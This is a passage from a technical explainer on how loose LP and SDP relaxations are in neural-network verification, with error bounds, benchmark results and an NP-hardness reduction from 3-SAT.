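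The matrix P has one row for the number 1, one for each input and one for each neuron. A network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons therefore gives a 1,285 × 1,285 matrix, with about 826,000 distinct entries. Each iteration of a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's side. On a four-core processor, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image for the SDP and 5 for the LP. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), SDPs remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and special hardware.

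Burer–Monteiro factorisation can reduce the computation by storing the vectors instead of the matrix and giving each vector only a few coordinates. For an n × n matrix, using two coordinates per vector reduces the number of unknowns from about n²/2 to 2n. Zhang used this method for the convolutional network, where each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

The smaller problem is not convex, however, so a solver can stop at a local maximum below the relaxation's optimum. The value it returns may then not be a valid upper bound for the network. To get a valid bound, the verifier must also prove that the solution is globally optimal by finding constraint multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite.

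For the doubly non-negative relaxation, many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail the test even when another would pass. (DNN)² therefore searches these sets for the one that maximises the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues currently run this search as another SDP of the original size, so their method reduces the work of finding a solution but not yet of proving it optimal.

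SDP-CROWN avoids the large matrix. Chiu and colleagues designed it for input sets that are balls, which the usual methods first enclose in a box. It takes the slopes of a linear bound from ordinary bound propagation and uses the SDP's dual to compute a better constant term. This adds one adjustable number per layer, compared with about n² for the SDP in a layer of n neurons.

The simplest case is a layer whose n preactivations lie in a ball of radius ρ around 0. Treating the neurons separately gives

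z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ (v₁ + … + vₙ)/2 + nρ/2.

SDP-CROWN replaces nρ/2 with √n·ρ/2. The smaller constant is valid because each z is (v + |v|)/2, and the absolute values of the n coordinates of a point in such a ball add up to at most √n·ρ.

The two-neuron example fits this case because its preactivations satisfy v₁² + v₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 4, so they lie in a ball of radius 2. The formula gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2, and therefore the full SDP value of 1 + √2, without solving an SDP. If the preactivations filled the whole box, they could all equal ρ at once, and no constant smaller than nρ/2 would be valid. For inputs in a ball, Chiu and colleagues ran the method on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

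## How is the error measured, and what bounds it?

Measuring the relaxation error directly requires computing the true value, which relaxations are designed to avoid. Researchers do this on small networks. On larger ones, they use substitutes that take less computation and theorems that bound the error in advance.

### Comparing with the true value

The standard way to find the true value is to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The MILP encodes the problem exactly by giving each unstable neuron an unknown that must be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues measure every relaxation against the MILP's solution.

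*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) checks the MILP by a second method, on networks with one hidden layer and three inputs. The planes on which some preactivation is zero cut the box into cells. Inside a cell every ReLU stays on or off, so the output is affine and its maximum over the cell lies at a corner. Each corner is a point where three planes meet, counting the faces of the box as planes. With 32 neurons and 6 faces, there are 8,436 triples of planes to try. Over 44 networks, the two methods' results differed by at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

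In the two-neuron example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the input square, so the only candidates are the centre and the four corners. The network outputs 2 at two of the corners and 0 at the other three points, which confirms the true value of 2. For an image with 784 pixels, each candidate would be a point where 784 planes meet, and there are far too many such points to list.

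Comparing the errors of two relaxations of the same problem does not require the true value, because it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. In the example, the LP value is 3 and the SDP value is 2.41, so the SDP's error is 0.59 smaller whatever the true value is.

Errors from different networks are harder to compare because doubling every coefficient in c doubles the error without changing the sign of the true value. Dividing the error by the true value removes this effect, but the ratio becomes meaningless when the true value is close to zero, which is when the error matters most for the verdict.

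### Using an attack when the true value is unknown

The network's output at any input in the set is a lower bound on the true value, so subtracting it from the relaxation's value gives an upper bound on the relaxation error. To tighten this bound, researchers search for an input with a high output by running an attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the input in small steps that increase the objective, and after each step it moves any coordinate outside the box back to the nearest edge.

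*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports this kind of gap, averaged over 90 cases (nine wrong classes for each of ten images). It also points out that the relaxation only has to be accurate for input sets small enough that an attack fails, because an attack that finds an unsafe input already settles the question.

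The gap between the relaxation's bound and the attack's result includes the amount by which the attack misses the true optimum, so a weak attack makes a relaxation look worse than it is. In the two-neuron example, PGD never moves if it starts at (−½, 0), where the objective is flat. The gap between its result and the LP value is then 3, although the LP's error is only 1.

### Counting certified inputs

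Many experiments report shares of test images instead of gaps. A classifier's *robust error* is the share of test images for which some input in the box gets the wrong class. The share for which an attack finds such an input is a lower bound on the robust error, and the share that a verifier fails to certify is an upper bound.

For one of the networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, these bounds were 9% and 18%. The images in between may be safe ones that the verifier failed to certify because of relaxation error, or unsafe ones that the attack missed. After the attack, the correct class still led by an average of 1.2 on the uncertified images and 4.5 on the certified ones, so Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would break some of the uncertified images.

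An exact solver that runs out of time also gives a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact answer. Salman and colleagues stopped their MILP solver after 3,600 seconds, and its bounds on the robust error met only for networks trained to minimise an LP-based bound.

The share of images certified is a poor measure of the error on any one image, because the same relaxation can certify most images on a network with wide margins and few on one with narrow margins. A single loose bound among an image's nine is also enough to leave it uncertified.

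Salman and colleagues also measure the error in units of the input. They search for the largest box size ε at which a relaxation still certifies an image, and compare it with the smallest ε at which PGD breaks the image. The largest truly safe ε lies between the two. The two-neuron example shows how this works when the safety limit is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5:

| Method | Value for box size ε | Largest ε certified |
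|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2ε | 1.25 |
| SDP | 2.41ε | 1.04 |
| LP | 3ε | 0.83 |

Rescaling the objective and the limit together leaves these sizes unchanged, so this measure is easier to compare across networks. But each image requires a separate relaxation for every ε that the search tries.

### Measuring the triangles

The size of each neuron's triangle measures how loose the relaxation is, and can be computed without solving an optimisation problem. The two obvious measures of size are the triangle's height, −ul/(u − l), which is its greatest vertical gap above the ReLU, and its area, −ul/2.

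These measures can rank neurons differently. Bounds of −1 and 1 give a height of 0.5 and an area of 0.5, while bounds of −0.4 and 4 give a smaller height of 0.36 but a larger area of 0.8. Doubling a neuron's weights doubles the height but quadruples the area. The height is more closely related to the relaxation error because it is in the same units as the neuron's output.

Neither measure depends on the objective or the other neurons. In the two-neuron example, both triangles have height 1 and area 2, but the LP error is 1 for maximising z₁ + z₂ and 0 for maximising z₁ − z₂. A bound that uses the triangles to limit the error therefore has to include the coefficients c.

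### A worst-case bound on the LP error

Anderson and colleagues prove such a bound for networks with one hidden layer, as Theorem 6 of their paper. Write cᵢ⁺ for the coefficient cᵢ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ⁻ for its absolute value if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Then

LP error ≤ Σᵢ [ cᵢ⁺ · uᵢ(mᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) + cᵢ⁻ · mᵢ ], where mᵢ = min(‖wᵢ‖\* · d, uᵢ).

Here d is the diameter of the input set, the greatest distance between any two of its points, and distance can be measured in any norm. The dual norm ‖wᵢ‖\* is the most that neuron i's preactivation can change when the input moves by a distance of 1, so the preactivation can differ by at most ‖wᵢ‖\* · d between two inputs in the set. For a box, it is natural to measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, which makes the diameter 2ε and the dual norm the sum of the weights' absolute values.

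The diameter enters because the LP and the network may reach their maxima at different inputs. The proof compares the LP's output for each neuron at one input with the real output at the other, and assumes the worst about both:

- If cᵢ is positive, the real neuron outputs 0 while the LP's output is on the triangle's upper line, as far to the right as the diameter permits.
- If cᵢ is negative, the LP outputs 0 while the real neuron outputs as much as the diameter permits.

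With tight preactivation bounds, which Anderson and colleagues assume, the formula becomes much simpler. Some input x gives an unstable neuron its upper bound uᵢ and another input x′ gives it its lower bound lᵢ, so

uᵢ − lᵢ = wᵢ·(x − x′) ≤ ‖wᵢ‖\* · d.

Since lᵢ is negative, uᵢ is smaller than uᵢ − lᵢ, and the minimum mᵢ is always uᵢ. The first term then becomes cᵢ⁺uᵢ and the second cᵢ⁻uᵢ, so the whole bound is just

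LP error ≤ Σᵢ |cᵢ|uᵢ.

The diameter can only matter for a neuron that is always on. Replacing such a neuron's lower bound with 0 means its bounds are no longer tight, and uᵢ can exceed ‖wᵢ‖\* · d.

Anderson and colleagues give Σ|cᵢ|uᵢ as a simpler and generally weaker consequence of their theorem. They also argue that for a small input set the theorem's bound is close to Σ cᵢ⁺ · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), the sum of the triangle heights weighted by the positive coefficients. The two are not close for unstable neurons with tight bounds, because shrinking the input set also shrinks uᵢ and lᵢ, so the minimum remains uᵢ. The weighted sum of heights is still a valid bound for input sets of any size, but for a different reason.

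### A sharper bound

The idea is to compare the LP and the network at the same input:

1. Solve the LP, and let x̃ be its optimal input and z̃ its neuron outputs.
2. Run the real network on x̃ to get outputs z. Since x̃ is in the input set, c·z is at most the true value.
3. The LP error is therefore at most c·z̃ − c·z, or Σᵢ cᵢ(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ).
4. Both outputs of neuron i now have the same preactivation, so z̃ᵢ − zᵢ is at least 0 and at most the triangle's height.
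5. Neurons with negative coefficients therefore add nothing to the sum, and

LP error ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ⁺ · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Anderson, Ma and colleagues proved the same formula in an earlier conference paper, *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020). Their proof assumes that the LP and the true problem share an optimal input, which may not be the case. The later Theorem 6 drops this assumption but gives a weaker bound. The argument above shows that the stronger formula holds without the assumption.

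The following table compares the bounds in three cases. The first two use the two-neuron example with different objectives. The third has one input x between −1 and 1, where z₁ and z₂ are both ReLU(x), z₃ is ReLU(−x), and the objective is z₁ − z₂ − z₃.

| Case | LP error | Sharper bound | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example, z₁ + z₂ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-neuron example, z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 1 | 4 |
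| Duplicate neurons, z₁ − z₂ − z₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

In the third case, the true value is 0 because z₁ and z₂ always cancel. The LP does not constrain them to be equal, so at x = 0 it sets z₁ to ½ and the other two outputs to 0. The error is then the full height of the first triangle, so no smaller multiple of the weighted heights bounds the error for every network.

For a neuron with a positive coefficient, Theorem 6's term is larger than the sharper one by a factor of 1 + uᵢ/|lᵢ|. This factor is 2 when the bounds are symmetric, but 40 when they are −0.1 and 3.9. With the latter bounds, the neuron is almost always on and its triangle is very thin, but Theorem 6's term still uses the whole upper bound.

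In the first case, the sharper bound is twice the actual error because it is calculated with both preactivations at 0, where the triangles are tallest. At the LP's optimal input (1, 0), both preactivations are 1, and each triangle is only 0.5 above the ReLU. A verifier that has already solved the LP can stop at step 3 and use the difference, 3 − 2 = 1, which equals the actual error and requires running the network only once.

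The sharper bound also shows how quickly the error falls as the input set shrinks. The conference paper notes that scaling all the preactivation bounds by some factor scales the sharper bound by the same factor. It also proves that the error is at most a constant L times the input set's diameter d, but that L may depend on the input set. The sharper bound gives an explicit L that works for every subset. A triangle's height is at most (uᵢ − lᵢ)/4, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖\* · d/4, so L can be ¼ Σ cᵢ⁺‖wᵢ‖\*.

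All of this applies to one hidden layer. In a deeper network, step 4 fails because the LP and the network can have different preactivations after the first layer, even at the same input. In the earlier example with z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5), the preactivation bounds are −1.5 and 1.5, so the last triangle has a height of 0.75, but the LP error is 1.

A valid bound must include the errors passed on from earlier layers. A ReLU never magnifies a difference, so the excess in z₃ is at most 0.75 plus the excess in z₁ + z₂. The excess in z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, which gives a bound of 2.75. Repeating this step for each new layer multiplies the accumulated excess by that layer's absolute weights, so the bound can soon become too large to be useful.

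### The rank-1 gap of an SDP solution

The SDP has no triangles to measure. Its error comes from dropping the requirement that the matrix P have rank 1, so Anderson and colleagues measure how far the solution is from meeting it. Their *rank-1 gap* is

g(P) = Σₖ (P[xₖ²] − P[xₖ]²),

with one term for each input coordinate. For an actual input, the entry for xₖ² is the square of the entry for xₖ, and every term is zero. If P described a random mixture of inputs, each term would be the variance of one coordinate. In the vector picture, it is the squared length of the part of Xₖ that is perpendicular to e.

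In the SDP solution of the two-neuron example, X₁ equals e and contributes 0 to the rank-1 gap, while X₂ is perpendicular to e with length 1 and contributes 1, so the gap is 1. We can compute the gap from the solution alone, without knowing the true value.

Anderson and colleagues prove that the gap is never negative and that it is zero if P has rank 1. The converse also holds. If the gap is zero, all the input vectors lie along e, and so do the preactivation vectors. The ReLU constraints then force each neuron's output to equal its true value.

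They also bound the gap before anyone solves the SDP. If coordinate k lies between lₖ and uₖ, the box constraint gives

P[xₖ²] − P[xₖ]² ≤ (uₖ − P[xₖ])(P[xₖ] − lₖ).

The right-hand side is largest at the midpoint, where it equals a quarter of the squared width. Adding up the coordinates gives

g(P) ≤ ¼ Σₖ (uₖ − lₖ)².

Both inputs in the example have width 2, so the bound is 2. The actual gap is half as large because the solution has x₁ = 1, at the edge of its range, where the right-hand side is zero. Anderson and colleagues point out that the bound is positive even when the SDP is exact. For instance, if the objective is z₁ alone, the solution is the actual input (1, 1) and the gap is 0, but the bound is still 2.

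The gap can be positive even when the relaxation error is zero. If no neuron uses a given input, the solver can assign that input any vector the box allows, which changes the gap but not the SDP value.

### Bounds on the SDP error

Anderson and colleagues bound the SDP's relaxation error separately, in Theorem 19. They again assume one hidden layer, and they scale each neuron so that its absolute weights add up to 1. This loses no generality, because the factor taken out of the weights can go into cᵢ. The bound is then

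SDP error ≤ Σᵢ [ cᵢ⁺ · q + cᵢ⁻ · mᵢ ],

where q is the largest absolute value that any input coordinate can take, and mᵢ has the same meaning as before. The first term arises because a neuron whose absolute weights add up to 1 cannot output more than q, even in the SDP. The proof compares this maximum with a real output of 0. In the two-neuron example, scaling changes the weights to ±½ and both coefficients to 2. Since q is 1, the bound is 4, compared with an actual error of 0.41.

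The bound depends on the size of the input values as well as the width of the input set. Suppose both inputs lie between 9 and 11 instead, and the preactivations are x₁ + x₂ − 20 and x₁ − x₂. This is the same problem with the origin moved, and the SDP's error is still 0.41, but q is now 11. Anderson and colleagues treat a constant as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1, so the absolute weights add up to 22 for the first preactivation and 2 for the second, and the bound becomes (22 + 2) × 11 = 264. The bound also does not tend to zero as the box around a photograph shrinks, because the pixel values stay the same size.

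Raghunathan and colleagues prove a bound on the SDP value that treats the neurons jointly. For d inputs between −1 and 1, the value is at most √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the Euclidean length of c and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For the two-neuron example, this gives 2.83, not far above the SDP value of 2.41. The bound applies to the value and not the error, but ‖W‖ can also be used to turn the rank-1 gap into a bound on the error.

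As with the LP, the argument starts by running the network on the solution's own input, which is the list of entries P[xₖ]. The SDP's output for neuron i exceeds the real output there by at most (|Vᵢ| − |vᵢ|)/2, where Vᵢ is the preactivation vector and vᵢ its projection onto e. This is at most half the length of the part of Vᵢ perpendicular to e. The rank-1 gap is the total squared length of the perpendicular parts of the input vectors, and the weights can stretch these by a factor of at most ‖W‖. Neurons with negative coefficients again add nothing, so

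SDP error ≤ ½ · ‖W‖ · ‖c⁺‖ · √g(P).

In the example, ‖W‖ and ‖c⁺‖ are both √2, so the bound is 1 using the actual gap of 1, and 1.41 using the advance bound of 2 on the gap. Moving the origin changes neither value, and both tend to zero as the box shrinks. For the layer with d inputs, d neurons and random ±1 weights, this bound grows no faster than d^1.5 with high probability, while the sharper LP bound is d²/2.

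## How large is the error on actual networks?

The relaxation error can be close to zero on one network and large enough to make the bound useless on another of the same size. How the network was trained often matters more than which relaxation is used.

Only some of the experiments compare a relaxation with the exact answer. Others compare it with an attack or with a second relaxation.

### The best possible single-neuron LP

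By 2019, the fast LP-based verifiers were all taking shortcuts, such as fixing the slopes by a rule and using loose preactivation bounds. Salman and colleagues wanted to know how much better these verifiers could get without giving up the triangle. They ran four methods on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits:

- the PGD attack
- the exact MILP, with a time limit of an hour
- Wong and Kolter's fast method, which fixes the slopes
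- the best LP of this kind, which gets every preactivation bound from an earlier LP and then solves the final LP exactly

The experiments took 22 CPU-years because of the last method. The table gives results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Adversarial training uses images that PGD has altered, and LP-based training minimises the fast method's bound. The final column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the gap between the attack and the fast method that the best LP closed.

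| Training | ε | Attack succeeds | Robust error (MILP) | Best LP fails | Fast method fails | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% | 35% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% | 18% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.4% | 53.4–94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 3% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% | 18% |
| LP-based | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 22% |
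| LP-based | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% | 70% |

In all eleven MNIST cases that Salman and colleagues report, the best LP closed between 3% and 36% of the gap on networks with normal or adversarial training, and between 22% and 71% on networks with LP-based training. So the shortcuts caused less than half of the gap on networks with normal or adversarial training.

The attack may account for some of the remaining gap, but the MILP results show that relaxation error accounts for much of it. On the adversarially trained network, the MILP proved about 66% of the images safe, while the best LP certified only 38%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network was safe and relaxation error alone prevented the LP from certifying it.

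With LP-based training and ε = 0.3, the attack was weaker than the best LP. The attack found no adversarial example for 2.6% of the images, although the MILP showed that all of them were unsafe. The best LP failed to verify only another 0.3%, which were safe. Measured against the exact answer rather than the attack, the best LP closed 95% of the fast method's gap.

Salman and colleagues also compared the methods by box size, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the smallest box in which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest box the LP-based methods could certify. With LP-based training, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. The LP falls short of the exact size by at most these ratios. In the two-neuron example,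 it falls short by a factor of 1.5.

In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) replaced the single-neuron triangle with a tighter LP relaxation that encloses each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The full LP can have exponentially many inequalities, so they wrote solvers that handle only a few at a time. They tested these on 2,567 images with a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and ε = 5/255. One of them got better bounds on average than a commercial LP solver given the triangle LP plus one extra inequality per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time. The experiment compares relaxations only with one another, so it shows that the error fell but not how much remained.

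### Exact errors on small networks

Zhang and colleagues measured the relaxation error itself in August 2026, by solving an MILP for every network they tested. Their main test used 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew every weight and constant uniformly between −1 and 1, and let both inputs range from −1 to 0.1.

The ordinary SDP left significant gaps on these networks. Zhang and colleagues solved the doubly non-negative relaxation with their low-rank method, (DNN)², and the result matched the MILP on 95% of the networks.

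They then varied the width of the single hidden layer and, separately, the number of four-neuron hidden layers, using 100 random networks per configuration. The SDP bound became progressively looser as either increased. Scale may explain part of the effect of width. When the weights come from a fixed range, a wider layer tends to produce larger outputs, which alone increases any error measured in units of the output.

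The doubly non-negative relaxation stayed exact almost everywhere. The solver, (DNN)², found the relaxation's optimum on 84% to 100% of the networks, depending on the configuration. Where it missed the optimum, the cause was solver failure, not relaxation error.

These networks are tiny and untrained, and their two-input boxes are very different from a box with 784 inputs. Solving the doubly non-negative relaxation directly also scales poorly. In a separate timing test, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons each. Zhang and colleagues list as an open question whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks.

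### Image classifiers with a ball as the input set

For larger networks, the evidence comes from attacks and from exact methods that may run out of time. Chiu and colleagues published a comparison using this kind of evidence in November 2026. Their input sets are Euclidean balls, so an attacker can change one pixel a lot or many pixels a little, as long as the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, stays within the radius.

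Their method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, is a form of bound propagation that keeps more of this set's shape. A layer's weights turn the ball into a stretched and tilted ellipsoid. α-CROWN encloses the ellipsoid in a box, and the earlier SDP-CROWN adds an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid itself, which is exact for the first layer's preactivations.

The table shows the percentage of images certified on five convolutional networks, trained normally or adversarially. The "attack limit" is the percentage of images for which PGD found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier can certify more.

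| Network and training | Radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 98 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

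The results in the last column come from splitting each problem into parts and bounding each part separately, with a limit of 150 seconds per image. They also give a minimum for the share of images that the other methods fail to certify because of relaxation error. On CNN-A-Adv, splitting proved 49% of the images safe. α-CROWN certified 0.5%, so relaxation error lowered its result by at least 48.5 percentage points, and lowered the unsplit affine-image method's result by at least 9.5. The remaining 14.5 points, between 49% and the attack limit of 63.5%, could be due to the relaxation, the time limit or a weak attack.

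These figures show how much a better relaxation can achieve on a fixed network. On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS, a verifier that combines bound propagation with splitting and extra inequalities, certified 13.5% of the images. The affine-image method certified 39.5% without splitting, in about 25 seconds per image. The figures are little evidence of how α-CROWN performs on boxes, the input sets for which it works best.

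### How the input radius changes the error

The three rows with normal training in Salman and colleagues' table all describe the same network. When ε increases from 0.02 to 0.03, the attack's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, but the best LP's failure rate rises from 26% to 66%.

A single neuron shows why the LP can deteriorate so quickly. Suppose its preactivation is 1 at the centre of the box and can move by up to r in either direction, so that its bounds are 1 − r and 1 + r. In the first layer, r is proportional to ε. The neuron is stable until r reaches 1, and from then on the height of its triangle is (r² − 1)/(2r):

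| r | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle height | 0 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Doubling r from 1.5 to 3 more than triples the triangle's height. A larger box also makes more neurons unstable, and the triangles of neurons that have only just become unstable grow especially fast. In a deeper network, the extra error from the first layer also widens the bounds in the next.

Chiu and colleagues saw the same kind of deterioration for balls. They averaged each method's bound on the classification margin over 20 images and nine wrong classes. The bounds were fairly close to one another at small radii, but as the radius grew, α-CROWN and the earlier SDP-CROWN loosened much faster than the affine-image method. The comparison includes an attack but no exact solution, so it doesn't give the error itself.

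### Why training can hide a weak relaxation

Two networks in Salman and colleagues' experiment have the same architecture and face the same box size, ε = 0.1, but have different training:

| | Adversarial training | LP-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Attack succeeds | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Best LP fails | 61.6% | 17.2% |

The two networks are about equally accurate and about equally robust to the attack. The same LP certifies more than twice as many images on the second network because its weights are better suited to the relaxation.

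LP-based training lowers an upper bound equal to the true value plus the relaxation error, so it can succeed by reducing either. The worst-case bound on the error from the previous section is a weighted sum of triangle heights. This suggests that training can reduce the error by keeping neurons stable across the whole box, narrowing the preactivation ranges of the unstable ones, or giving those neurons small coefficients.

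Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different relaxation errors. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the task is to maximise ReLU(x + 2) − x. The neuron is always on, so the LP gives the true value of 2. Now replace ReLU(x + 2) with

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2.

This also equals x + 2 for every x, so the true value is still 2. But both new neurons are unstable, and at x = 0 the LP can set the first to ½ and the second to 0, which raises the LP's value to 2.5.

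Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter deliberately makes changes of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, it takes an existing network and safety property and makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes, which produces harder test problems for verifiers. Training for certification has roughly the opposite effect, but it can also change what the network computes.

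Training a network to have a small relaxation error can make it much less accurate. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, LP-based training with ε = 0.4 produced a network on which the best LP failed to verify 83.6% of images, close to the true robust error of 83.2%. But the network misclassified 68% of unaltered images, so the small relaxation error was of little use.

Another example is the networks that Chiu and colleagues call Lipschitz-regularised, which are trained to limit how much the output can change when the input moves a short distance. A very crude method bounds this change by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. The only property of the ReLU it uses is that the ReLU never magnifies a difference. This method certified 77.5% of the images on one regularised MNIST network, not far below the attack limit of 84.5%, but none on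 the five networks in the earlier table.

A high certified percentage is therefore evidence of a tight relaxation only if another method has certified a much lower percentage on the same network. A tighter relaxation also doesn't always lead to a better network. Salman and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues, who got the best verified accuracy of the time by training networks with interval bounds, which are often very loose.

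### What complete verifiers can now settle

Relaxation error matters less to someone who only needs a verdict if splitting can remove it in a reasonable time. The best current evidence on this is the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 queries, each about whether a particular network satisfies a particular property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%). It combines α-CROWN's bounds with extra inequalities and branch-and-bound, which keeps splitting a query until it has settled every part.

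The competition also included a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. Because both tools use the same family of bounds, comparing them gives a rough idea of how often the relaxation is too loose on the full input set:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved safe by SuperSimple | Proved safe by α,β-CROWN | Unsettled by α,β-CROWN |
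|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 150 | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 | 0 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifiers) | 200 | 0 | 139 | 23 |

On MalBeWare, the relaxation was almost always enough on its own. On ACAS Xu, it failed on 85 of the 139 safe queries, even though the networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of the difference could come from hardware, as SuperSimple ran without a GPU. These counts don't measure the size of the error.

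The zero for TinyImageNet is less striking than it looks because the people who proposed that benchmark left out images that CROWN could verify, which removed most of the easy cases. The benchmark's results therefore describe the harder images rather than typical ones.

Network size does not predict difficulty very well. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these queries allow changes to only a single pixel, which can leave most neurons stable. The CORA networks have just seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, yet 28 of their queries remained unsettled, with an average time limit of 30 seconds.

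Even training for certification does not make every query easy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional networks with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Timed out |
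|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, there are fewer timeouts at the larger radius, whereas increasing the radius on a fixed network leads to more. This is probably because training for a larger radius pushes the weights more strongly toward values that keep the bounds tight, which also results in much lower accuracy.

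Kaulen chose 60 of these queries for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, finding 11 unsafe and proving 27 safe. SuperSimple's attack also found 11 unsafe, but SuperSimple, which cannot split, proved none safe.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, depending on how many of the timed-out images are safe. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the wide network could be more robust even though its certified percentage is lower.

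## Why can no efficient relaxation be accurate on every network?

Each of the efficient relaxations described so far is loose on some networks. A relaxation that was accurate on every network and ran in polynomial time would solve an NP-hard problem, so none exists unless P = NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose true value determines the puzzle's answer.

### From a logic formula to a network

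The puzzle is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three different variables that can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", let

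s = x_A + (1 − x_B) + x_C,

and let the clause contribute 1 − ReLU(1 − s) to the output. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, s counts how many of the clause's three parts are true. The contribution is 0 if none of them is true, and exactly 1 if one, two or three are.

Inputs between 0 and 1 spoil this. If every input is ½, then s = 1.5 in every clause, and every clause contributes 1 whatever the formula says. The network therefore needs a penalty for each variable:

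M(xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)).

The expression in brackets equals xᵢ when xᵢ ≤ ½ and 1 − xᵢ when xᵢ > ½. The penalty is therefore M times the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and it is zero only at those two points.

The output is the sum of the clause contributions minus the penalties. With m clauses, it can't exceed m. It equals m only if every penalty is zero and every clause contributes 1, which means that the inputs encode a satisfying assignment. The maximum is therefore m exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

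A verification query also needs a safety limit that separates satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Let M be the largest number of clauses in which any one variable appears. Moving an input by a distance δ to the nearer of 0 and 1 reduces the penalty by Mδ and lowers the contribution of each clause containing that variable by at most δ, so it never lowers the output. Some optimal input therefore consists only of zeros and ones, and the true maximum output is the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. This is a whole number, so the network satisfies the limit "output at most m − ½" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

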